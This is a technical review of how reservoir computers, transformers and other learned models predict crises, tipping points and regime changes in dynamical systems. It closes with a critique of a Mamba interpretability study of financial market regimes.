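When μ is slightly below 4, x moves irregularly between 0 and 1, and its chaotic values stay a little above the unstable fixed point at 0. The largest value x can reach is μ/4, which follows x = 0.5, and the smallest comes one step later. This minimum is 0.077 at μ = 3.92, 0.049 at μ = 3.95, and 0 at μ = 4, where the chaotic attractor (the set of values that x keeps visiting) touches the fixed point. When μ is above 4, x can exceed 1, which makes the next value negative, and x then decreases towards minus infinity. This sudden destruction of a chaotic attractor is called a boundary crisis.

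Sisodia and Jalan (2025), in *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction*, trained a 400-unit reservoir at μ = 3.92, 3.93, 3.94 and 3.95. In the closed-loop reservoir, the chaos collapsed at about μ = 3.9985. A straight line through the smallest values of the time series at μ = 3.92 and 3.95 reaches zero at μ = 4.002, which is nearly as accurate. But using that line requires knowing that the chaos collapses when the smallest value reaches zero, while the reservoir received only the time series and μ.

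Chaos can disappear in several ways, so a collapse at the right value doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. To check the mechanism, Sisodia and Jalan looked for the reservoir's fixed points. They used a method called directional fibres because they considered ordinary searches from random starting states too difficult in 400 dimensions.

Let g(h) be the change in the state during one step, and choose a random direction d. The method looks for states where g(h) = s d for some number s. This gives 400 equations in 401 unknowns (the 400 numbers in the state, plus s), so the solutions generally form a curve. At a fixed point g(h) is zero, so every fixed point lies on this curve, at s = 0. The method follows the curve and records each place where s passes through zero. If the curve has separate pieces, following only one can miss some fixed points.

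The search found seven fixed points, two of them stable. Sisodia and Jalan multiplied these and the states on the chaotic attractor by the output weights to get values of x. One of the unstable fixed points gave a value near 0. The attractor reached this fixed point near μ = 4, where the chaos ended, as in the logistic map.

Another unstable fixed point in the reservoir closely followed 1 − 1/μ, the logistic map's other fixed point. In the original map, two separate bands of chaotic values merge at μ = 3.68, when they reach this point. In the reservoir, the bands merged at μ = 3.64, also when they reached the corresponding fixed point. This merger occurred well below the lowest training value, so the reservoir extrapolated below its training range as well as above it.

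This is good evidence for the same mechanism but doesn't establish it, because two states that give the same output can be far apart in the other 399 dimensions. The attractor could therefore meet the fixed point in the output without meeting it in the hidden state. Measuring the distance between them in the full state would show whether they meet there.

The reservoir's behavior after the collapse depends on details of the training, because the training data contained evidence that the chaos would end but not of what would replace it. The reservoir's units stay between −1 and 1, so its state can't diverge to infinity as the logistic map does, and it settled at a stable fixed point instead. When Sisodia and Jalan used more widely spaced training values (3.80, 3.85, 3.90 and 3.95), the collapse still came near 4, but the reservoir then alternated between two values.

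### Why the reservoir gets the lifetime right

Just above μ = 4, x moves chaotically for a while before it escapes. The average time before escape is proportional to (μ − 4)^(−1/2), and the exponent follows from the shape of the map. For μ = 4 + e, with e small, the highest point of the map is 1 + e/4. A value of x at distance δ from 0.5 lands μδ², or about 4δ², below this maximum. It lands above 1 and escapes if δ is less than √e/4, so the escape window is √e/2 wide.

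The chance of hitting the window at each step is its width times the density of chaotic values near 0.5. For the logistic map, the density there is about 0.64, so the chance is about 0.32√e. The average lifetime is the inverse of this, or about 310 steps at μ = 4.0001 and 160 at μ = 4.0004.

Kong and colleagues had reported that a reservoir could predict the average time before a collapse. Sisodia and Jalan used a single trained reservoir to find out why. They plotted each output against the next and got the same parabola as for the logistic map, with its peak at 0.5. The outputs also had a similar distribution. The argument about the escape window therefore applies to the reservoir too, and lifetimes measured from 10,000 starting points gave the same exponent.

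The 2025 paper describes the density of chaotic values as uniform, but the density is much higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. In *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) say only that the density is uniform near the escape window, which is enough for the argument.

Matching the exponent is a weaker test than it may seem, because any map with a smooth, rounded peak at the escape point gives 1/2, provided the density there is well behaved. Sisodia and Jalan also trained a reservoir on the Gauss map, x_{t+1} = exp(−10x_t²) + β, which has a different formula but the same exponent, and the reservoir reproduced that exponent too. The reservoir also reproduced a more specific feature of the map. Although it was trained only on β values up to −0.685, chaos ended near β = −0.68 and then reappeared at higher β, as it does in the original map near −0.6.

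### Comparing reservoirs with transformers

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, gave reservoirs and transformers the same task. One of their four systems is a food chain in which consumers eat a resource and predators eat the consumers. When K, the environment's carrying capacity for the resource, is below 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while and then the predators die out.

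Zhai and colleagues trained a reservoir network and a transformer at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input. Both predicted several cycles well at these values. When tested at K = 1.0, the reservoir network predicted that the predator population would fluctuate and then collapse, while the transformer predicted that it would keep fluctuating.

The other three systems were a power grid, the Ikeda map (a model of laser light in an optical cavity) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. In the main experiments, the researchers trained 50 networks of each kind and ran each from 20 stretches of data. They raised the parameter step by step and recorded the value at which the output collapsed, if it did.

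| System | Last training value | True threshold | Reservoir runs that collapsed | Average predicted threshold | Transformer runs that collapsed | Average predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.150 |
| Power grid | 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | none |
| Flame fronts | 198 | 200.04 | 94% | 200.16 | 30% | 200.33 |

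Zhai and colleagues' table includes transformers that predicted a collapse, although they write that none did. Their statement is true only of the example runs just above each threshold. In the food chain, the transformers that predicted a collapse did so only when K exceeded the threshold by about 15 times the distance between the threshold and the last training value. On flame fronts, the transformers that predicted one overshot the threshold by only 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the reservoirs.

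The comparison favored the transformers in some ways, since they received at least around a hundred times as much data and a wider range of parameter values in which to collapse. Making them smaller or larger didn't help, and neither did training them at 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation for their failure.

In other ways the reservoirs had an advantage. The researchers optimised the reservoir's settings separately for each system, including the scale and offset of the parameter input, but used the same transformer settings for the three smaller systems. Adding a parameter offset alone to the transformer didn't help. The researchers also trained the transformers with noise at a level of 0.05. The power grid's training values differ by only 0.00005, so the noise would have hidden those differences if it also reached an unscaled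 parameter input.

The reservoirs were also more accurate within the training range. On the food chain, their prediction error was 0.002, compared with 0.026 for the transformers. The transformers may therefore have extrapolated worse because they learned the system less accurately, rather than because of their architecture. The main comparison includes no fully trained RNN, state-space model or simple feedforward network, any of which would help to separate these explanations.

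Zhai and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic explanation. A reservoir is a dynamical system, and its state becomes an approximate copy of the system that drives it. As the parameter changes, the copy changes smoothly and can lose its attractor when the original does. They argue that a transformer is only a fixed function from a window of past values to the next value, with no internal state that could become unstable.

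This account of transformers is not convincing. When a transformer's predictions are fed back as inputs, its input window becomes the state. Each step adds the latest prediction and drops the oldest value, and this update can have attractors and bifurcations like any other. Some of these transformers did collapse. Predicting the food chain doesn't require a long memory either, because the next populations depend only on K and the current three populations, which both models receive.

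Alternatively, the transformers may have learned to ignore the parameter. Their window held up to 512 values, about ten cycles of the food chain. That may be enough to identify the training condition the data came from. Training transformers with much shorter windows would test this.

The idea that a reservoir copies its driving system has more support. Jalan and colleagues review a theorem by Hart and colleagues about reservoirs driven by a system with an n-dimensional state. If the reservoir has more than 2n + 1 units, and the system and weights meet certain conditions, there is a positive probability that the reservoir's state is a smooth relabelling of the system's state. Some choice of output weights then makes the closed-loop network conjugate to the system. But the theorem doesn't show that ridge regression finds those weights, or that they still work at a new parameter value. It also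 requires recurrent weights that shrink every state vector. The food-chain reservoir fails this condition because the largest eigenvalue of its recurrent weight matrix has magnitude 2.3.

### Where the mechanism can no longer be traced

The logistic-map analysis worked because the output is a single number and the crisis involves a fixed point. Some other transitions in this map are harder to explain. Near μ = 3.857, the chaotic attractor suddenly expands when it meets an unstable cycle of three values. The trained reservoir's attractor expands at almost the same μ, but Jalan and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to find the cycle in the hidden state and show that the attractor meets it. They also warn that two systems can have similar bifurcation diagrams (plots of long-run behaviour against the parameter) without sharing a mechanism.

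They therefore rely on an indirect test, which measures how fast nearby states separate over short stretches of a run. When the attractor expands, the distribution of these rates in the logistic map combines a sharp peak from the old attractor with a bell curve from the enlarged one. The reservoir's distribution has the same two parts. This is better evidence than a matching diagram because it compares the stability of the motion as well as the values visited, but it doesn't show that the three-value cycle exists in the reservoir. A direct search may still be possible, since the standard fixed-point method has found saddles in a network of 1,000 units and could be used to look for states that return to themselves after three steps.

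A reservoir can also predict a transition but get its type wrong. *Prediction of Nonlinear Oscillations in a Jumping Quarter-Car Model Using Reservoir Computing* (2026) studies a model of a car's suspension that can lose contact. The reservoir was trained at three settings with regular motion and correctly predicted chaos beyond them, but it predicted a gradual change where the real one is abrupt. The paper suggests that the reservoir's smooth dynamics average out the abrupt loss of contact. Smoothness can't be the whole reason, because the reservoir trained on the logistic map is just as smooth and still collapsed suddenly.

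In systems with more variables, a crisis is usually more complicated than an attractor meeting a fixed point. Sisodia and Jalan trained a 400-unit reservoir on the Hénon map, a chaotic map with two variables, at parameter values from 1.38 to 1.41. The reservoir reproduced the map's crisis, which happens at about 1.426. At that value, the original map's attractor collides with the boundary between starting points that stay chaotic and those that escape. States on this boundary lead to a saddle. One can draw the boundary in a plane, but Sisodia and Jalan call it "virtually impossible" to visualise the corresponding surfaces in 400 dimensions and pinpoint the mechanism. The food chain is harder still, because states on its boundary lead to an unstable cycle whose length in the reservoir is unknown.

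Researchers might be able to test for a collision without plotting anything. They could take one state that stays chaotic and another that escapes, and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find a point on the boundary. If the mechanism is the same, the distance from the attractor to the nearest boundary points should shrink to zero at the predicted crisis.

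## Where predictions of new regimes fail or cannot be checked

The researchers who tested reservoirs on food chains and logistic maps knew the true equations, so they could check predictions about new regimes. Those equations also changed smoothly between the training conditions and the new ones. Real data usually come without equations, and trends seen in one regime may not continue into the next.

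### Two systems with the same data

Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

In a system that follows dx/dt = x − x³, a positive x settles at 1 and a negative x settles at −1. Suppose a second system follows the same rule for positive x but follows dx/dt = x − x³/9 for negative x, so that a negative x settles at −3. The two rules join smoothly at zero, and a positive x never becomes negative in either system. Recordings that start from positive values are therefore identical for both systems, and collecting more of them would not reveal the difference.

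An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. In this example, data from one basin cannot be used to locate the attractor in the other. Similarly, a system could follow one rule for values of a parameter p up to 1 and gain an extra term proportional to (p − 1)³ above that. Recordings made at lower values would not show the extra term.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, made this argument precise for multistable systems, which have several attractors. They measure a model's error in two ways, both averaged over starting points. The statistical error compares how much time the true and modelled trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting points from which the model has the wrong long-run behaviour. They judge this by where the trajectory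 ends up and by its Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby states separate or converge. If a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

A problem is called strictly learnable if every model in the permitted class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the other basins. Whether a problem is strictly learnable therefore depends on the class.

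Suppose first that the permitted rules are weighted sums of functions from a fixed list, as in SINDy, which fits equations to data by selecting a few terms from such a list. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is usually enough to determine the rule in the other basins too. For instance, if we know that dx/dt is a cubic polynomial in x, its values at four different positive points determine all the coefficients, and therefore the attractor at −1. The patched rule with an attractor at −3 is not a single cubic, so it is not permitted.

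The theorem holds only if the trajectory does not satisfy an algebraic equation that makes different sets of coefficients equivalent. A recording that stays at x = 1 fails this condition because x and x³ are equal there. Göring and colleagues give a two-variable example with two cycles. On the outer cycle, x² + y² = 1, so the system's long equations reduce to dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = −2x. SINDy could not recover the full system from that cycle, but it could from a trajectory containing the inner cycle.

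A multistable problem is generally not strictly learnable if the model class includes every rule with continuous derivatives. The proof requires that the unseen region does not consist of a single motion that eventually passes near every point. Under these conditions, infinitely many models fit the training basins perfectly but have at least a fixed amount of error elsewhere. Collecting more data from the same basins or changing the training loss does not rule these models out.

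This proves that bad models exist, but training might still avoid them. To find out, Göring and colleagues used the Duffing system,

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

which comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. They trained three widely used kinds of model 50 times each on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced those trajectories but failed in the other basin, and more data from the first basin didn't help. With data from both basins, the same architectures learned the whole system.

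Training can destroy a correct solution. When 20 networks that had learned both basins continued training on only one, their error on the other rose about 20-fold, while their error on the training basin hardly changed. The usual initial weights also favour simple dynamics, since networks with small random weights started with a single fixed point. Larger initial weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

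The two Duffing basins are mirror images, so someone who knew this could solve the problem with a network that has the same symmetry, such as a tanh network without bias terms. But that knowledge would come from outside the data. In a survey of 59 papers on learning dynamical systems, Göring and colleagues counted only three uses of explicitly multistable systems, so the usual benchmarks rarely test this kind of generalisation.

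### Building in how parameters act

Without a list of the right functions, a model needs some other assumption about how the system changes. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, add such assumptions to hierarchical models, which learn a whole family of related systems at once. Each system j gets its own weights from a learned number, the latent feature l_j:

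θ_j = θ_c + l_j θ_v

All systems share θ_c and θ_v. Earlier models of this kind usually needed new data to model a system in a new regime. Trede and colleagues attribute this to three mismatches between those models and physical systems.

In physical equations, a parameter typically acts in only one or two places. The Lorenz parameter ρ, for instance, affects a single entry of the Jacobian. But the latent feature can affect every weight, and a spurious effect too small to notice during training grows in proportion to the distance from the training range. It may eventually cause a bifurcation that the real system doesn't have. The remedy is to penalise large entries in θ_v and limit its rank.

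Another mismatch is that a single feature ties the position of a fixed point to the stability around it. For example, the one-variable model dz/dt = −(1 + l)z + 1 + 3l, with one feature l, has its fixed point at (1 + 3l)/(1 + l). This is 1 at l = 0 and 2 at l = 1, but it never exceeds 3 however large l becomes. In the Lorenz system, the two outer fixed points keep moving apart as ρ grows. Trede and colleagues therefore use feature splitting, in which one feature controls the weights that affect the Jacobian and another controls those that only shift the dynamics. If the second feature sets only the constant term in the example, the fixed point becomes 1 + 3l and can move without limit.

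The remaining mismatch affects models that advance in discrete steps. If two quantities grow at rates p and 2p, and one step multiplies the first by g, it multiplies the second by g². A model whose multipliers both depend linearly on l can't maintain this squared relationship as l changes. The line tangent to g² at g = 1 gives 1.2 instead of 1.21 at g = 1.1, but 2 instead of 2.25 at g = 1.5.

Trede and colleagues estimate the missing term rather than remove this error, and they treat extrapolation as reliable while the estimate stays below a chosen tolerance. But the estimate relies on the assumption that the model has otherwise recovered the dynamics correctly, and the tolerance doesn't identify where a new regime begins. Their experiments also don't test this problem, because the squared term in the theorem is zero in both test systems.

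They tested the other two remedies by zero-shot prediction, in which the model receives no data from the new regime. They used the Selkov system, which describes the chemical reactions by which cells break down sugar. They trained models on the system's approach to a resting state at values of its inflow b from 0.8 to 1.1, then used them to predict its behavior at values down to 0.3. The system oscillates when b is between about 0.42 and 0.79. Models with feature splitting predicted both the start of the oscillations and the return to rest.

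The onset is easier to predict than the return to rest because it is only 0.01 below the training range, where disturbances already die out very slowly. Predicting the return is stronger evidence because the trend in the decay rate has to reverse, so extending it with a straight line would predict the onset but not the return. The published bifurcation diagrams show the best run for each kind of model, chosen by how well it matched the truth, but the median over ten runs also favoured feature splitting.

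For the Lorenz system, the models were trained at ρ from 5 to 22.5, where every trajectory settles at a fixed point, and tested up to 35. Models with a sparse, low-rank θ_v produced chaos beyond the transition, while unconstrained models failed there. Feature splitting alone was not enough, and combining the remedies gave the lowest error. On the Selkov system, splitting accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the sparsity penalty did not consistently help.

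The Lorenz training data contained more information about chaos than the resting states alone provide. The trajectories started from points scattered widely over the state space, and above about ρ = 13.9 such trajectories can wander irregularly from side to side before they settle. The training data may therefore have included much of the chaotic motion as a temporary phase. Patel and Ott's reservoir, whose output left the butterfly-shaped attractor, may have lacked such data.

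### When a latent feature matches a parameter

Trede and colleagues note that, in earlier hierarchical models, the learned features often correlated strongly with the control parameter, sometimes linearly, although nobody had given the models its value. This is less surprising when only one parameter varies, because the training systems then differ in nothing else, and any feature that distinguishes them smoothly has to be a function of that parameter. The correlation would be more informative if several parameters varied independently and each matched its own feature.

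Forecasting still requires the parameter. To predict the behaviour at a new value of p, Trede and colleagues fit a curve to the features and known parameter values of the training systems, and extend it to the new value. They choose between two power laws and a parabola by testing each on training systems left out of the fit. They conclude that extrapolation is feasible "without explicit knowledge of the true control parameters", but this applies only to learning the features. Without the parameter values, someone could increase l until the model changed regime, but wouldn't know which physical condition that corresponded to.

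This procedure gives a checkable account of the feature. It maps l to p and predicts that setting l to the value for a new p will produce the dynamics at that p. The Selkov and Lorenz tests could have refuted this prediction. But l stays constant during a run, so the account doesn't cover the hidden state that changes from step to step. In the Lorenz models, that state had 12 numbers for a system with three variables, and the match between l and ρ doesn't show what those 12 numbers represent.

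### Forecasting from a drifting time series

In many real systems, nobody can measure the drifting parameter. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, therefore use only the time series. They divide it into overlapping windows and train a new reservoir on each. For a system near rest, they find the closed-loop reservoir's fixed point and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how slowly disturbances die out. They then fit a curve to the eigenvalues from successive windows and extend it to the value at which the fixed point loses stability.

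The Hénon map shows why extrapolating the dominant eigenvalue can predict a transition early. From the map's equations, this eigenvalue at the fixed point is −0.867 when p = 0.25 and −0.925 when p = 0.30. A straight line through these values reaches −1, where the fixed point becomes unstable, at p = 0.365. The true value is about 0.3675. In the test by Li and colleagues, p drifted from 0.25 to 0.40 over 20,000 steps, so a forecast made at p = 0.30 would come about 9,000 steps before the transition.

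The reservoir estimates the eigenvalues from data, and its estimates stayed close to the true values in the simulations. Li and colleagues prove that the estimated and true eigenvalues are equal if the reservoir's output follows the true system exactly and the relevant direction in the hidden state affects the output. They do not show that training produces a model this accurate. The data must also contain some noise to show how the system recovers from disturbances.

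For oscillating systems, Li and colleagues use an analogous multiplier that measures how disturbances change over one cycle. For chaotic systems, they use the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in chaos. The exponent gives less warning. In the Lorenz system, it drops suddenly from a positive value to zero when chaos ends, leaving no steady trend to extend. They suggest raising an alarm when the exponent falls below 0.8 in that system and below 0.06 in the flame-front equation, but there is no obvious way to choose these thresholds without already knowing the transition.

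In simulations, they measured success by the error in the predicted time and by how early the forecast became accurate. On eight real datasets, including the onset of a voice, a power-grid failure and past changes in climate, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They labelled the last 30% of windows before each transition as the warning period. The AUC is the probability that a random window from this period gives a stronger signal than a random earlier one. Their method had the highest or nearly highest AUC on every dataset.

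But a clock would score a perfect 1 on this test, because time always increases towards the transition. All eight datasets end in a transition, so the test can't measure how often the method raises a false alarm in a system that stays stable. A high AUC also doesn't show that the predicted date is right.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic. They used sea temperature and salinity from 1900 to April 2024. The fitted trend reaches the critical value around 2064, or before mid-century if they fit only the indicators since 1996. The forecast changes by more than a decade depending on where the fit starts, and nobody can check either version for many years. Both versions assume that the drift continues as before, and the method has not yet been validated for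 transitions caused by the speed of a change rather than its size.

### Predicting what a different noise level will do

Noise can change a system's regime. Without noise, the logistic map with μ = 3.54 cycles through four values, but it becomes chaotic if enough random noise is added at every step. In *One-shot prediction of noise-induced bifurcations with reservoir computing*, Akashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) train a reservoir at one noise level and then use it to predict the behaviour at others.

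Let the data follow y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + εv_{t+1}, where v is random noise with mean zero and ε sets its strength. Least squares fits the average next value for each current value, so the noise averages out and the fit approaches f. Feeding the reservoir's outputs back as inputs then predicts the behaviour without noise. Adding noise of a chosen strength to each output before feeding it back predicts the behaviour at that strength.

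Removing noise in this way requires only the time series. To predict the effect of more noise, researchers must also specify the noise distribution and where the noise enters the system. Akashi and colleagues prove that noise removal works for a one-variable system if the noise is independent from step to step and averages zero, and if a sufficiently large reservoir without memory can approximate f. With biased noise, the reservoir would learn a shifted rule.

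The reservoir was judged by comparing its Lyapunov exponents, attractor shape and output frequencies with those of the true system. After training on chaotic, noisy data from the logistic map, it recovered the noise-free cycle. In a map based on a chemical reaction, noise instead makes chaotic motion more orderly, and the reservoir recovered the chaos from the orderly data. For a Lorenz system that noise makes first chaotic and then orderly again, the reservoir reproduced the overall pattern but failed at some noise levels.

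This is consistent with the results of Göring and colleagues, because the rule f is the same at every noise level and noise pushes the system into more of its state space. Training data from a noise-free cycle of four values give a flexible network only four points on the logistic map's parabola, while noise fills in the curve around them. When Akashi and colleagues trained on noise-free cycles, they had to include trajectories approaching the cycle from 100 different starting points. Predictions for the logistic map were most accurate when the training data contained weak noise, with a strength of about 0.001.

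The successes also show little about memory. In several of these experiments, the recurrent weights were set to zero, so the hidden state depended only on the latest input. For the logistic map, a small amount of memory gave the best predictions at other noise levels, but the training error alone did not show this. Someone with data from only one noise level would therefore have had no direct way to find the best amount of memory.

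### Market regimes that came from the labels

Financial data have no known equations, and even their regimes depend on how researchers define them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba to predict five-day returns for 50 large S&P 500 companies, using data from 2004 to 2025. They wanted to know whether its hidden states distinguished rising (bull), falling (bear) and sideways markets.

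The labels came from a hidden Markov model that sorted days into three groups using the S&P 500's daily return and 20-day volatility, the gap between long- and short-term interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. Roy and colleagues report 57% alignment between its bear label and official recession dates. A perfect score on these labels would therefore mean agreement with another fitted model rather than with an established fact about the market.

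They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's hidden state and used the resulting features to predict the label. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of days the classifier calls bear that really have that label) and recall (the share of bear days it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging F1 over the three regimes weights rare and common regimes equally. If half the days are bull days, a classifier that always predicts "bull" is right half the time but has an average F1 of 0.22.

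An earlier version of the study reported an F1 of 1.00, and this result passed the usual checks, including shuffled labels, later time periods and separate tests on market crises. But the network's inputs included variables that helped define the labels, and it was also trained to predict the labels as an auxiliary task. Both problems were present in every time period, so testing on new periods couldn't reveal them.

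To separate the two causes, Roy and colleagues varied them in a 2×2 design:

| | Overlapping inputs kept | Overlapping inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the label | about 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Not trained to predict the label | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

The near-perfect score required both, plausibly because training only on returns does little to make a network preserve the variables that define the label, while a network trained on the label needs them to predict it well.

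Even with both problems addressed, the comparisons suggest that a score of 0.398 does not show that the network had learned something about regimes. The table also gives scores for an independent label, which Roy and colleagues built from sources outside the network's inputs.

| What the classifier received | F1, original label | F1, independent label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (logistic regression) | 0.435 | 0.341 |
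| Features from the trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features from an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Hidden states of the trained Mamba | 0.346 | 0.334 |

An untrained network's features retain much of the information in its input, so they can predict a label that the input already predicts. Training raised the score on the original label by only 0.034, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs outperformed both networks. On the independent label, random features scored 0.315, so none of the methods did clearly better than chance.

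The controls left some overlap between the inputs and the original label. Roy and colleagues removed a volatility index, the interest-rate gap and the market return from the inputs, but kept the S&P 500's 20-day volatility, which helps define that label. The low score is therefore not the result of removing too much, and the independent label is the cleaner test.

Even that test can't show how a capable model would represent regimes. The raw inputs predicted the independent label no better than chance, so there may have been little for the network to represent. The network was also slightly worse at its own task, predicting returns, than a constant guess would be (R² = −0.008).

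The original study's other findings also disappeared under the controls. It had described some layers as crisis detectors and others as noise filters, based on their timestep gates. With the controls, the average gate in the first layer was 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets, which means a state component with a = −1 keeps 48.4% of its old value in bear markets and 48.8% in bull markets. The differences were similarly small in the other layers.

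Sudden changes in the features did not reveal when the regime changed either. Of the days a detector flagged, 2.2% were real transitions; when Roy and colleagues shifted the true transition dates at random, the average was 2.1%. A detector based on jumps in the gates also did no better than chance. Deleting the active features greatly increased the prediction error, but because the network had no predictive skill, this shows only that the features affect its output.

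Only a handful of features survived, and these follow broad financial stress. One correlated at 0.79 with the St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index and another at 0.72 with official recessions, although neither series was an input. The features tracked two other measures of market risk only weakly. Roy and colleagues think the features probably encode the volatility of the inputs, which tends to rise in times of stress. Repeating the correlations with an untrained Mamba would show whether they depend on training.
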